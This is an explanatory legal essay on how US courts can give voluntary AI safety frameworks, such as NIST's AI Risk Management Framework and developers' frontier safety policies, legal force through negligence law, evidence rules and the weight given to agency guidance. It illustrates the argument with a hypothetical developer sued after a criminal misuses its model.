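# How Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Become Legally Binding Through Courts

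## What does it mean for a court to make a voluntary document binding?

In the United States, most of the detailed advice on managing the risks of artificial intelligence is in voluntary documents, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. A federal science agency wrote the best known one, private standards bodies wrote others, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own safety policies. But if a company ignores such a document and someone is harmed and sues, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company took enough care, and a voluntary document may be the only written account of what enough care looks like. Courts faced the same problem with buildings, machinery and medicine long before AI.

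A court that uses a voluntary document in this way gives it some effect on the outcome of one dispute, but does not turn it into a law. Whether the document affects later cases depends on who decided what. A jury's verdict settles the matter for the two sides and sets no precedent, so the next jury can reach a different conclusion about the same document. When an appeals court rules on a point of law, the lower courts beneath it have to follow the ruling, so the document can then matter in every similar case in that jurisdiction.

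### Five kinds of document

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A regulation binds much as a statute does, but an agency issues it under a power that a statute gives the agency, normally only after publishing a draft and taking public comments. In 2025, for example, California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations applying the state's employment discrimination law to software that screens job applicants.

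Agency guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or what good practice is, issued without the procedure that makes a regulation binding. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on how makers of AI-enabled medical devices can plan for software updates is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations." Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, it has been unsettled how much weight a judge should give an agency's reading of a statute.

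Private bodies write technical standards. In 2023, for example, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization should manage its AI systems. Although the standard uses the word "shall" throughout, its requirements apply only to an organization that wants to claim it meets them. Such an organization can pay an outside auditor to certify that it does.

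The last kind is a policy that a company writes for itself and can change when it likes. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how it handles catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls "our voluntary framework" in the opening sentence.

Only statutes and regulations bind a company on their own. Guidance, private standards and company policies gain legal force through something else, such as a jury's finding, a statute that names the document, or a judge's order.

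### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The voluntary document that American lawmakers and lawyers cite most often is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in January 2023. In a 2020 statute, Congress directed NIST to write such a framework but did not require anyone to follow it, and NIST describes it as "voluntary". NIST does not regulate AI companies and cannot punish them for disregarding its advice. The AI RMF is therefore guidance on good practice from an agency that has no AI law to interpret or enforce.

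NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern**: set policies and make particular people responsible for AI risk across the organization.
- **Map**: work out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm.
- **Measure**: test for those risks and keep track of them.
- **Manage**: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and plan for what happens when something goes wrong.

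NIST lists outcomes that an organization should reach under each function. One outcome under Measure is that the organization regularly evaluates its system for safety risks. The framework sets no passing score, and NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will tolerate. This makes the AI RMF as easy to adapt to a bank or a hospital as to an AI laboratory, but it also makes the framework harder to use in a lawsuit. A lawyer can show that a company never tested for a risk, but it is harder to show that a company tested too little when the document doesn't specify how much testing is enough. In 2024 NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, also voluntary, that suggests more specific actions.

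### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The first appeared in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

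Most of these policies work the same way. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it during development. Once a model reaches a level the developer has set, called a capability threshold, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and strengthens barriers to misuse. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

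OpenAI has applied a safety threshold under its own rules, with no court involved. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High," and during development for one that reaches "Critical." In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused some of its training work and kept its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and said that with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

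The three best-known frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's current version is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, according to the list of versions that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. OpenAI's appears to be version 2, dated April 15, 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but it does not seem to have released a successor. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model under the framework in October, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

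These dates matter in court because a lawyer has to establish which version a company had in place when the events happened. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Versions before the third generation committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current, third generation separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A patient injured in 2025 would therefore have quite different commitments to cite than a patient injured in late 2026.

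Some of the policies' commitments are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have reached only 54 percent. This vagueness limits what a court can do with a policy, since a judge can hardly find that a company broke a promise when it is unclear what the company promised.

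SB 53 has begun to blur the distinction between voluntary and required frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping two sets of documents. Anthropic addresses the statute in separate compliance papers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices correspond to California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The voluntary document can therefore be more demanding than the compliance document, which gives an injured person's lawyer a reason to use it.

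### What an injured person has to prove

Most American injury lawsuits rest on state law, so the details vary by state. The usual claim is negligence. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things.

| Element | The question | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant owe the plaintiff any obligation to take care? | The judge, as a question of law |
| Breach | Did the defendant fall below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of someone in its position? | The jury |
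| Causation | Would the harm have happened anyway? If not, is it the kind of result for which the defendant should answer? | The jury |
| Damage | What loss did the plaintiff suffer, of a sort the law compensates? | The jury, within limits the judge sets |

The plaintiff has to show that her account of breach, causation and damage is more likely true than not. A judge can decide any of these questions instead of the jury if the evidence allows only one reasonable answer, and in a trial without a jury the judge decides everything. Voluntary documents bear mainly on breach because they describe what a careful organization does, and breach depends on whether the defendant did it.

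A plaintiff can win a strict product liability claim without proving carelessness. She has to prove that a product was defective when it left the maker's hands and that the defect caused her harm, so a maker who took every precaution can still lose. The defect may be in the manufacture of a single unit, in the design, or in the warnings. In practice, design claims overlap with negligence because many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative was available, which raises much of the same argument about what a sensible maker would have done. A framework can serve as evidence that a safer design or a clearer warning was feasible. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a "product" at all.

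### Four degrees of binding force

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, builds a model that is good at finding security flaws. A published framework recommends that, before release, developers hire outsiders to test whether they can prompt a model into giving help it is meant to refuse. Larkfield skips the test to meet a launch date. A month later, a criminal prompts the model into helping him attack a hospital's network. The hospital's systems go down, surgeons postpone an operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury. She sues Larkfield for negligence. Assume the judge finds that Larkfield owed her a duty, which is far from certain because courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime.

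A court can let the jury weigh the framework as evidence. The patient's lawyer shows it to the jury, and an expert explains why the recommended test matters. Larkfield's witnesses answer that the company ran a different test and that half its competitors also skip the recommended one. The jury can side with either party. If the jurors think the evidence is evenly balanced, the patient loses because she has the burden of proof.

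Now suppose the law in her state creates a **rebuttable presumption** that a developer who departs from the framework was careless. Once the patient proves that the framework recommended the test and that Larkfield skipped it, the burden shifts to Larkfield. In the weaker form of presumption, the company only has to produce some evidence that it acted reasonably, and the jury then decides as before. In the stronger form, it has to persuade the jury that it acted reasonably, so the patient now wins the evenly balanced case she lost earlier. If Larkfield offers nothing, she wins on breach in either form.

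Under a **conclusive rule**, skipping the recommended test is itself the breach. The quality of Larkfield's own test doesn't matter, and the judge may decide the question of breach before trial. The patient can still lose her case on causation, which the rule does not settle. Larkfield may argue that the recommended test would not have uncovered the trick the criminal used, or that he would have turned to a rival's model.

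**A duty enforceable in itself.** If Larkfield skipped the test and no harm followed, a negligence claim would fail because negligence requires damage. But if a statute requires developers to carry out the tests in the framework and lets the state's attorney general enforce it, the attorney general can sue over the omission alone and ask for a penalty. If a judge has already ordered Larkfield to run the test, the omission may be contempt of court.

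A framework can protect a company from liability as well as expose it. If Larkfield had run the test, a court could have treated that as evidence of reasonable care, or as grounds for a presumption in the company's favor. Under a type of legal provision called a safe harbor, running the test could even have been a complete defense, and the patient would lose even if her expert could show that any sensible engineer would have done more. Whether a legal rule favors the company or the patient, and how strongly, can matter more to both sides than the framework's wording.

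Six routes lead from a voluntary document to one or more of these degrees:

1. Lawyers in negligence cases offer industry standards and official guidance as evidence of reasonable care.
2. Judges give weight to an agency's published views when they interpret a statute.
3. Injured people use a company's own safety policy against it.
4. Regulators, states and private parties sue over public safety promises that a company has broken.
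5. Legislatures write statutes that point to a framework, as a requirement or as a safe harbor.
6. Judges order a company to follow a standard.

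## How does negligence law use industry standards and official guidance?

Most jurors don't know how a careful company in the defendant's trade behaves, and they can learn this from a published standard. They see the standard only if a lawyer offers it as evidence and the judge admits it. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions involving technology, from railroads to digital platforms. They found that lawyers and judges argued mostly over whether a standard would help or mislead the jury, and much less over whether it defined the care the law requires. The sample was fairly small and left out unreported rulings, but the pattern held across very different technologies.

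### How a standard reaches the jury

In the earlier example, a patient sued the fictional company Larkfield after a criminal used its AI model to attack her hospital. Her lawyer hires an expert, perhaps someone who tests models for a living. Before trial, the expert writes a report that identifies the framework, explains why it recommends outside testing, describes which developers use outside testers, and compares Larkfield's conduct with theirs. Larkfield's lawyers question the expert under oath, then ask the judge to exclude the framework from evidence.

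A party who wants to keep a safety code out of evidence may first object that it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. A safety code fits the definition because the people who wrote it did so outside the trial and are not there to testify. This objection usually kept voluntary codes out of evidence until the late 1950s. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) traces the change. In 1934 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let a plaintiff use the National Electrical Safety Code against a power company, on the ground that the code only expressed its compilers' opinions. Alabama's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 1939, in a case about a roofer who died after brushing against a city's power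 lines.

In 1964 the New Jersey Supreme Court admitted construction safety manuals because a large part of the industry had approved them, which made them more than one writer's opinion. The rules of evidence also loosened. Under the federal rules, a lawyer can now read passages from a publication to the jury if an expert relies on it and the judge accepts it as a reliable authority. By 1975 even the Fifth Circuit had changed its position. It admitted Federal Aviation Administration advisory circulars on landing at uncontrolled airports, after pilots on both sides testified that pilots customarily followed them.

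A federal agency wrote the AI RMF after public consultation, so the hearsay objection to it is probably weak. Evidence that AI developers actually follow the document, comparable to the pilots' testimony, is harder to supply.

Larkfield can also object that the framework is irrelevant. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts look at whether a standard applies to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. Lawyers regularly run into this problem when they offer workplace rules written for employers in a suit against the manufacturer of a machine. Larkfield could argue that the framework addresses businesses that use AI rather than companies that build it, or that it covers accidents and not crime. If the framework came out a month after the model's release, it would show little about what Larkfield should have known. A judge can also exclude a relevant document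 if jurors are likely to mistake it for law, which is a real danger with any document that has a government seal.

The judge also checks the expert's method. The expert has to explain how evaluators decide whether a test is adequate and why Larkfield's test was not. Reading out the recommendation and saying that Larkfield ignored it is not enough, because the jurors could do that themselves.

If the framework is admitted as evidence, the judge's instructions usually let the jury decide how much weight to give it. Kritchevsky quotes New York's model instruction, under which a custom "may be considered some evidence" of reasonable conduct. In Pennsylvania, jurors who find that the defendant violated a standard must consider the violation along with all the other evidence. Under the general rule on custom, the jury can disregard evidence of the custom completely.

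### The tugs without working radios

A developer sued for skipping a test that its competitors also skip will argue that it followed industry practice. Opposing lawyers usually respond by citing *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank off New Jersey. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which sued the tugs' owner over the towing.

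The weather bureau broadcast a forecast from Arlington, Virginia, every morning and evening. Four other tows heading north had taken shelter behind the breakwater after receiving the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong." It went out about two hours before the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* passed the breakwater, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Neither tug received it because their radio sets were broken. The sets belonged to the masters personally, and the tug company had neither supplied them nor checked that they worked.

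The trial judge found that nearly all coastal tugs used radio, according to CaseBriefsCo's case summary, *The T.J. Hooper*. That finding meant the tug company had fallen behind its own industry. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal decision, did not accept the finding. He wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios and that the others left the matter to their crews. He therefore had to decide whether a company could defend itself by showing that its industry had not adopted a precaution.

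In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand ruled that a tug company could not excuse its lack of working radios by showing that other tug companies also went without them. Common practice is usually reasonable, but an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and they warned of dangers that crews could not learn about any other way. Tugs needed these warnings more than other ships did because they could hardly maneuver while towing half a mile of heavy barges. The court held the tug company liable together with the barge owner, whose pumps had failed.

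Lawyers quote the case for Hand's statement that even a universal practice can be careless. He did not need that point to decide the appeal, because some tugs had radios and some did not. When practice is divided, he wrote, a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right. Larkfield's position is similar, since half of its competitors run the test it skipped. Hand and his colleagues decided whether the tugs' owners had been careless themselves because shipping cases normally have no jury. In an ordinary injury suit, the jury would decide that.

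The case involved no written standard, though *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on it to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law. The case shows that a company cannot excuse its conduct by pointing to what its competitors do, but not that the company must follow a published document's recommendations. Hand's reasoning could even help a plaintiff argue that a framework's requirements are too weak, since an industry that writes its own standard may require no more than it already does.

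### The Hand formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described how to weigh a precaution. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, at a crowded Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but nobody knew it was leaking. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended, which would reduce the damages the owner could recover.

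Hand looked through the earlier decisions, found no general rule, and concluded that the answer depended on three things: the probability that a barge will break away (P), the size of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The court held that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, because workers were constantly moving barges around a busy wartime harbor. It left open whether the barge also needed someone at night, and Hand suggested that custom might settle that question.

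Suppose the outside test that Larkfield skipped would have cost $400,000, including delay costs, and that a successful attack on a hospital causes $30 million in harm. The test's value depends on how much it would have lowered the probability of such an attack. If it would have cut the probability from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would have reduced expected harm by 0.02 × $30 million, or $600,000. That is more than the test would have cost, so Larkfield was careless.

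Each side can change the result by changing an estimate:

| Whose estimate | Cost of the test (B) | Fall in probability (P) | Harm (L) | P × L | Was skipping it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's | $400,000 | 2 points | $30 million | $600,000 | Yes |
| Larkfield's, with a lower risk | $400,000 | 1 point | $30 million | $300,000 | No |
| Larkfield's, with a higher cost | $1 million | 2 points | $30 million | $600,000 | No |
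| Either side's, for a second outside test | $400,000 | 0.5 points | $30 million | $150,000 | No |

A framework's recommendation mainly affects the jury's estimate of P. The jury has to judge Larkfield by what a careful developer would have known before the release, and Larkfield will say that nobody then had reason to expect more than a one-point difference. The jury is less likely to believe this if a published document had already named the risk and recommended the test. The recommendation can also affect the jury's estimate of B. If competitors routinely buy the same test, it has a market price, and Larkfield will struggle to persuade the jury that it would have cost a million dollars. The recommendation hardly affects L, because the hospital's losses do not depend on it.

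As the last row of the table shows, a framework such as the AI RMF supports doing some testing, but it offers no way to tell whether a second test was worth the money.

Juries seldom see figures like these. Under model jury instructions, jurors usually consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nobody can precisely estimate the chance that a criminal will misuse an AI model. Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer.

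### What the Restatement provides

Negligence rules in most states come from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes these rules in works called Restatements. A Restatement is voluntary and binds a state's courts only when its judges adopt it, but judges adopt large parts of them. Three sections of the institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) are relevant here.

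| What the defendant did | Section | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the custom of its trade | 13 | Evidence of reasonable care, but the jury can still find negligence |
| Departed from custom in a way that increased the risk | 13 | Evidence of negligence, but the jury can still find that it took reasonable care |
| Broke a safety statute without an excuse | 14 | Negligence, if the statute aims to prevent this type of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff |
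| Obeyed the statute | 16 | Evidence of reasonable care, but the jury can still find negligence |

Voluntary standards come under section 13. Under its official commentary, which Kritchevsky sets out in detail, private standards and agency recommendations count as custom if the evidence shows that they are equivalent to a custom. A framework's weight therefore depends on how many companies follow it. As evidence of custom, an expert on frontier AI could cite METR's finding that nine of twelve published safety policies include conditions for halting a release. If few companies have adopted a recommendation, the expert would have to rely on the reasoning behind it.

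Departing from custom usually hurts a defendant more than following it helps. Clarence Morris, a law professor whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern rule, gave three reasons. If others in the trade take a precaution, it is feasible. A verdict against the defendant will not force the whole trade to change. The defendant also either failed to learn about the precaution or decided against it. Yet Morris could not find a case in which a judge had ruled for the plaintiff on this ground without leaving the question to the jury. A company can still argue that the custom is foolish, or that it dealt with the same risk in another way. Larkfield would make the second argument about its own test.

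Section 14 sets out the rule of **negligence per se**, under which breaking a safety law is itself a breach of the standard of care. The Restatement excuses some defendants, such as those who tried reasonably hard to comply or would have created a greater danger by complying. It does not excuse a defendant because everyone else breaks the law too. Kritchevsky reports that a strong majority of states follow negligence per se, while about a dozen treat the violation only as evidence of negligence and four treat it as creating a rebuttable presumption of negligence.

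Under section 16, a statute normally sets a minimum, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect the same treatment for AI developers, who will generally need to comply with regulations to avoid liability but could still be liable if they do. A legislature can change this by making compliance a defense.

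### Why negligence per se does not reach voluntary documents

Kritchevsky identifies an 1841 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision as the first negligence per se case. The court condemned a ship's crew for anchoring at night in a busy river without the customary lights, although no law required them. Later courts narrowed the rule to violations of law. Few explained why, but in 1973 Iowa's Supreme Court reasoned that it would be wrong for a jury to approve conduct the legislature had forbidden. That reasoning doesn't apply to a safety code written by a contractors' association, because a jury that excuses a violation of the code isn't overriding the legislature.

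The same reasoning covers government advice. The Restatement's commentary places an agency's "mere recommendation" outside the rule, and that describes the AI RMF.

Whether a legislature has adopted a standard can therefore matter more than what is in it. In 1955 North Carolina's Supreme Court considered a fire that the plaintiff blamed on bad wiring. The state's building code had incorporated the National Electrical Code, and a statute had ratified the building code, so the court ruled that a violation was negligence per se. Three years later the same court heard a case about a telephone lineman who died when a telephone line touched a power line. His family relied on the National Electrical Safety Code, a separate document that the legislature had not adopted, and the court ruled it inadmissible. Most courts today would admit that code as evidence, but violating it would still not be conclusive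 proof of negligence.

Kritchevsky finds it hard to defend giving violations of law more weight than violations of private codes, which count only as evidence of negligence, since experts usually write the codes and generalists write the laws. She proposes treating violations of law as evidence too, unless the legislature clearly intended more. This would give juries more power, but it would not give voluntary standards more force.

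Even if a legislature adopted the AI RMF, violating it might not count as negligence per se. That doctrine replaces the jury's judgment with a definite rule, such as a minimum distance between a wire and a roof. If a statute copied the framework's outcome on regular safety evaluations, a jury would still have to decide how often "regular" means and what counts as an evaluation.

### Defective products and punitive damages

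States disagree about whether industry standards are relevant in a strict product liability case, which depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful the manufacturer was. Pennsylvania excludes them. In *Sullivan v. Werner*, a man fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to tell the jury that its design met industry and government standards. The trial judge excluded that evidence, a state appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court affirmed in 2023 without a majority opinion. The argument for exclusion is that compliance shows how responsibly the manufacturer behaved, which is irrelevant in these cases, and that a whole industry can make products with the same defect.

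Most states admit evidence about industry standards because it can help a jury judge whether a design was reasonable and whether a safer one was available. Fryc goes further in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a March 2026 post for the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and suggests that following widely adopted standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI. But Hurwitz and Lu found in their survey that compliance is almost never conclusive. If courts come to treat chatbots as products, a jury in one state could hear about a developer's NIST compliance while a jury in Pennsylvania does not.

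Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Plaintiffs usually have to show more than carelessness to get them. They need evidence of something close to a conscious disregard of other people's safety, so proof that a company followed a recognized standard helps show that it acted in good faith.

Fryc lists three cases in which manufacturers met industry standards and still could not rely on them. In a 1994 Georgia case, General Motors had resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In a 2008 Tennessee case, DaimlerChrysler knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned customers. In a 1995 Georgia case, the tire maker Uniroyal Goodrich had knowingly endangered people. What these companies knew counted against them. A thorough testing program may therefore help an AI developer's case on breach but hurt it on punitive damages, if the tests reveal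 a danger and the developer releases the model anyway.

### Have courts used the NIST framework as the standard of care?

Fryc's post opens by claiming that judges already rely on the AI RMF and similar frameworks to define the standard of care, in strict liability as well as negligence. If this were true, the framework would already be partly binding across the country. But later in the post, Fryc writes only that courts "can" use such frameworks, and the cases in the footnotes support only this weaker claim.

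Two courts have accepted that voluntary guidelines can help show what reasonable care is. A South Carolina appeals court did so in 2000 in a case about a child's injury on a school playground, and a federal court did so in 2012 in a suit against a cruise line. Both rulings came more than ten years before the AI RMF, so neither addresses it. The Pennsylvania scaffold ruling and the three punitive damages cases also predate it.

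The only AI lawsuit in Fryc's footnotes is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Fryc cites it to show that plaintiffs are turning to product liability. The best-known ruling in the case came in May 2025, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarizes it as holding that the company's chatbot may be a product. The judge was deciding whether to dismiss the suit before trial, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle how much care the company had to take.

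As of early December 2026, no court appears to have used the AI RMF to define the standard of care. A web search turned up no such opinion, but many trial court rulings appear only in paid databases, others are never published, and a jury that relied on the framework would not have to explain its verdict. Lawyers may well have offered it as evidence in cases that later settled. Still, a ruling that used the framework to define the standard of care would be a landmark, and the law firms and academics who follow AI litigation would probably have written about it. *Negligence & AI* (Och, April 2026) still described courts as taking up AI cases without a single federal standard for harmful use.

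The claim is best read as a reasonable forecast. Courts have admitted comparable documents for decades, and the trade site Forkast has reported that plaintiffs in data breach cases already cite NIST's separate cybersecurity framework. But a court could admit the AI RMF as evidence without letting it define the standard of care.

### Is the framework too open-ended?

The law professor Bryan Choi doubts that the AI RMF can do even this much. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes it as a list of broad values, such as safety, fairness and explainability, on which people readily disagree. Choi objects that it sets no thresholds, but his more serious complaint is that, as NIST acknowledges, experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure these risks. Two careful developers could therefore test the same model, reach opposite results and both claim to have followed the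 framework. He sees a precedent in ordinary software, where decades of effort have not produced an agreed definition of reasonable practice, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another.

Choi's preferred alternative comes from medicine. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession, and where the profession is divided, a doctor who follows a respectable minority is not negligent for doing so. The same approach could let AI developers follow different practices, while requiring experts to testify in open court about what the industry's practices are. Choi would add lists of the worst practices, like those that exist for cybersecurity, so that juries could recognize conduct that nobody defends.

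This would largely reverse *The T.J. Hooper* for AI, since plaintiffs could no longer base a claim on a practice that the whole industry neglected. Medical malpractice law has also been moving away from reliance on custom. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute finished a new Restatement on medical malpractice in 2024 that judges doctors by what a reasonable physician would do. Custom informs that standard but no longer determines it.

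The better reply to Choi is that a framework can be useful in court even if it is too imprecise to serve as the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Some failures are easy to identify even under a vague framework. If Larkfield never tested its model for misuse, a jury does not need a passing score to see that it did not follow NIST's recommendations. The framework would also help prove that the risk was known, which the patient needs for P in Hand's formula.

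Hurwitz and Lu take a position between these two. Most safety codes recorded what an industry had learned from years of accidents, but AI standards have been written before much of that experience exists. They therefore expect judges to admit AI standards mainly as support for expert testimony, and to be reluctant to let them define a company's duty or excuse it from liability.

If a developer did some testing and the plaintiff argues it should have done more, Choi's objection holds. The jury would have to rely on what the experts can show about other developers' tests, which those companies may not have published.

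## How much weight does agency guidance carry after the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision?

Although a jury usually decides whether a company took reasonable care, a judge decides what a statute means. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with AI software that rejects women far more often than men. A rejected applicant sues under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. Congress wrote Title VII long before employers used software to score résumés, so the two sides disagree about what it requires. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, has published its interpretation, and the judge must decide how much weight to give it.

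From 1984 to 2024, federal judges often had to defer to agencies, which meant accepting an agency's reading of a statute in place of their own. Loper Bright ended that requirement, but judges can still give an agency's reading some weight under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944).

### Men waiting for a fire alarm

In the Supreme Court case *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, sued for overtime. They worked day shifts, and on three or four nights a week they also had to stay in or near the company's fire hall. Alarms were rare, and the men slept, played pool or dominoes and listened to the radio. The company paid them a small sum for each alarm they answered. The lower courts ruled that none of the waiting was work under the Fair Labor Standards Act.

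The federal official who administered the act had published a bulletin saying that some waiting time counted as work and some did not, depending on how free the employees were to do as they liked. In a brief to the Court, he concluded that the company should pay for the hours in the fire hall, except those the men spent sleeping and eating.

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court ruled that the Wage and Hour Administrator's view of when waiting counts as work did not bind courts, because he had not reached it by hearing both sides of a dispute. But he knew more about workplaces than a judge was likely to learn from one case, and the justices thought the same standards should apply in government and private suits unless there was a very good reason for them to differ. They told judges to weigh such a view by how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, how sound its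 reasoning was, whether it had been consistent, and anything else that made it persuasive. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* weight. The workers won a new hearing because the trial judge had wrongly assumed that waiting could not be work.

### Forty years of Chevron

In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court gave judges a two-step test for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. They first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even if they would have read the statute differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), this rule was based on the assumptions that Congress leaves gaps for agencies to fill, and that agencies know more than judges about the statutes they run and are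 more accountable to voters.

The end of *Chevron* affected regulations more than guidance, because *Chevron* deference rarely applied to guidance. In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Court considered a Customs Service ruling letter that reclassified the Mead Corporation's day planners so that they were no longer free of import duty. Ruling letters were informal documents that any of 46 local customs offices could also issue. The Court held that *Chevron* applied only if Congress had given an agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. A ruling letter could earn *Skidmore* weight at most. Jacobi and Mickel (2025) explain in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* that policy statements, manuals and enforcement guidelines usually didn't qualify for *Chevron* deference either.

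A separate rule covers an agency's reading of its own regulations. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which still stands after *Loper Bright*, kept deference to such readings but narrowed it. A judge must first use every ordinary tool of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, draw on its expertise, and be its official and considered position, not an argument its lawyers devised for the case. An agency that has already issued a regulation touching AI could therefore win deference for guidance explaining an ambiguous word in it. Guidance explaining a word in a statute would get less.

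### What Loper Bright changed

The owners of several family fishing businesses challenged a federal rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their herring boats. Congress had let the government require observers but had not specified who would pay for them on those boats. Two appeals courts upheld the rule using *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that directs courts reviewing agency actions to decide "all relevant questions of law." He wrote that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and that judges must find it.

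The Court did not overrule *Skidmore*. Roberts wrote that an agency's reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it at about the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law.

Agencies have more room when Congress chooses to leave a decision to them, which it can still do. It can tell an agency to define a term, as when it let the Labor Secretary define "casual" babysitting work under the minimum wage law. It can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a program, or describe the agency's duty with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned its way to its decision. If a future statute told a federal agency to require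 "appropriate" safety testing of AI models, judges would probably leave much of the choice of tests to the agency.

But a flexible word gives an agency discretion only if it describes the agency's task. If Congress required developers to take "reasonable" care and let injured people sue, judges and juries would decide what was reasonable. Even when an agency has discretion, that discretion has limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary," but the agency lost because it had refused to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate.

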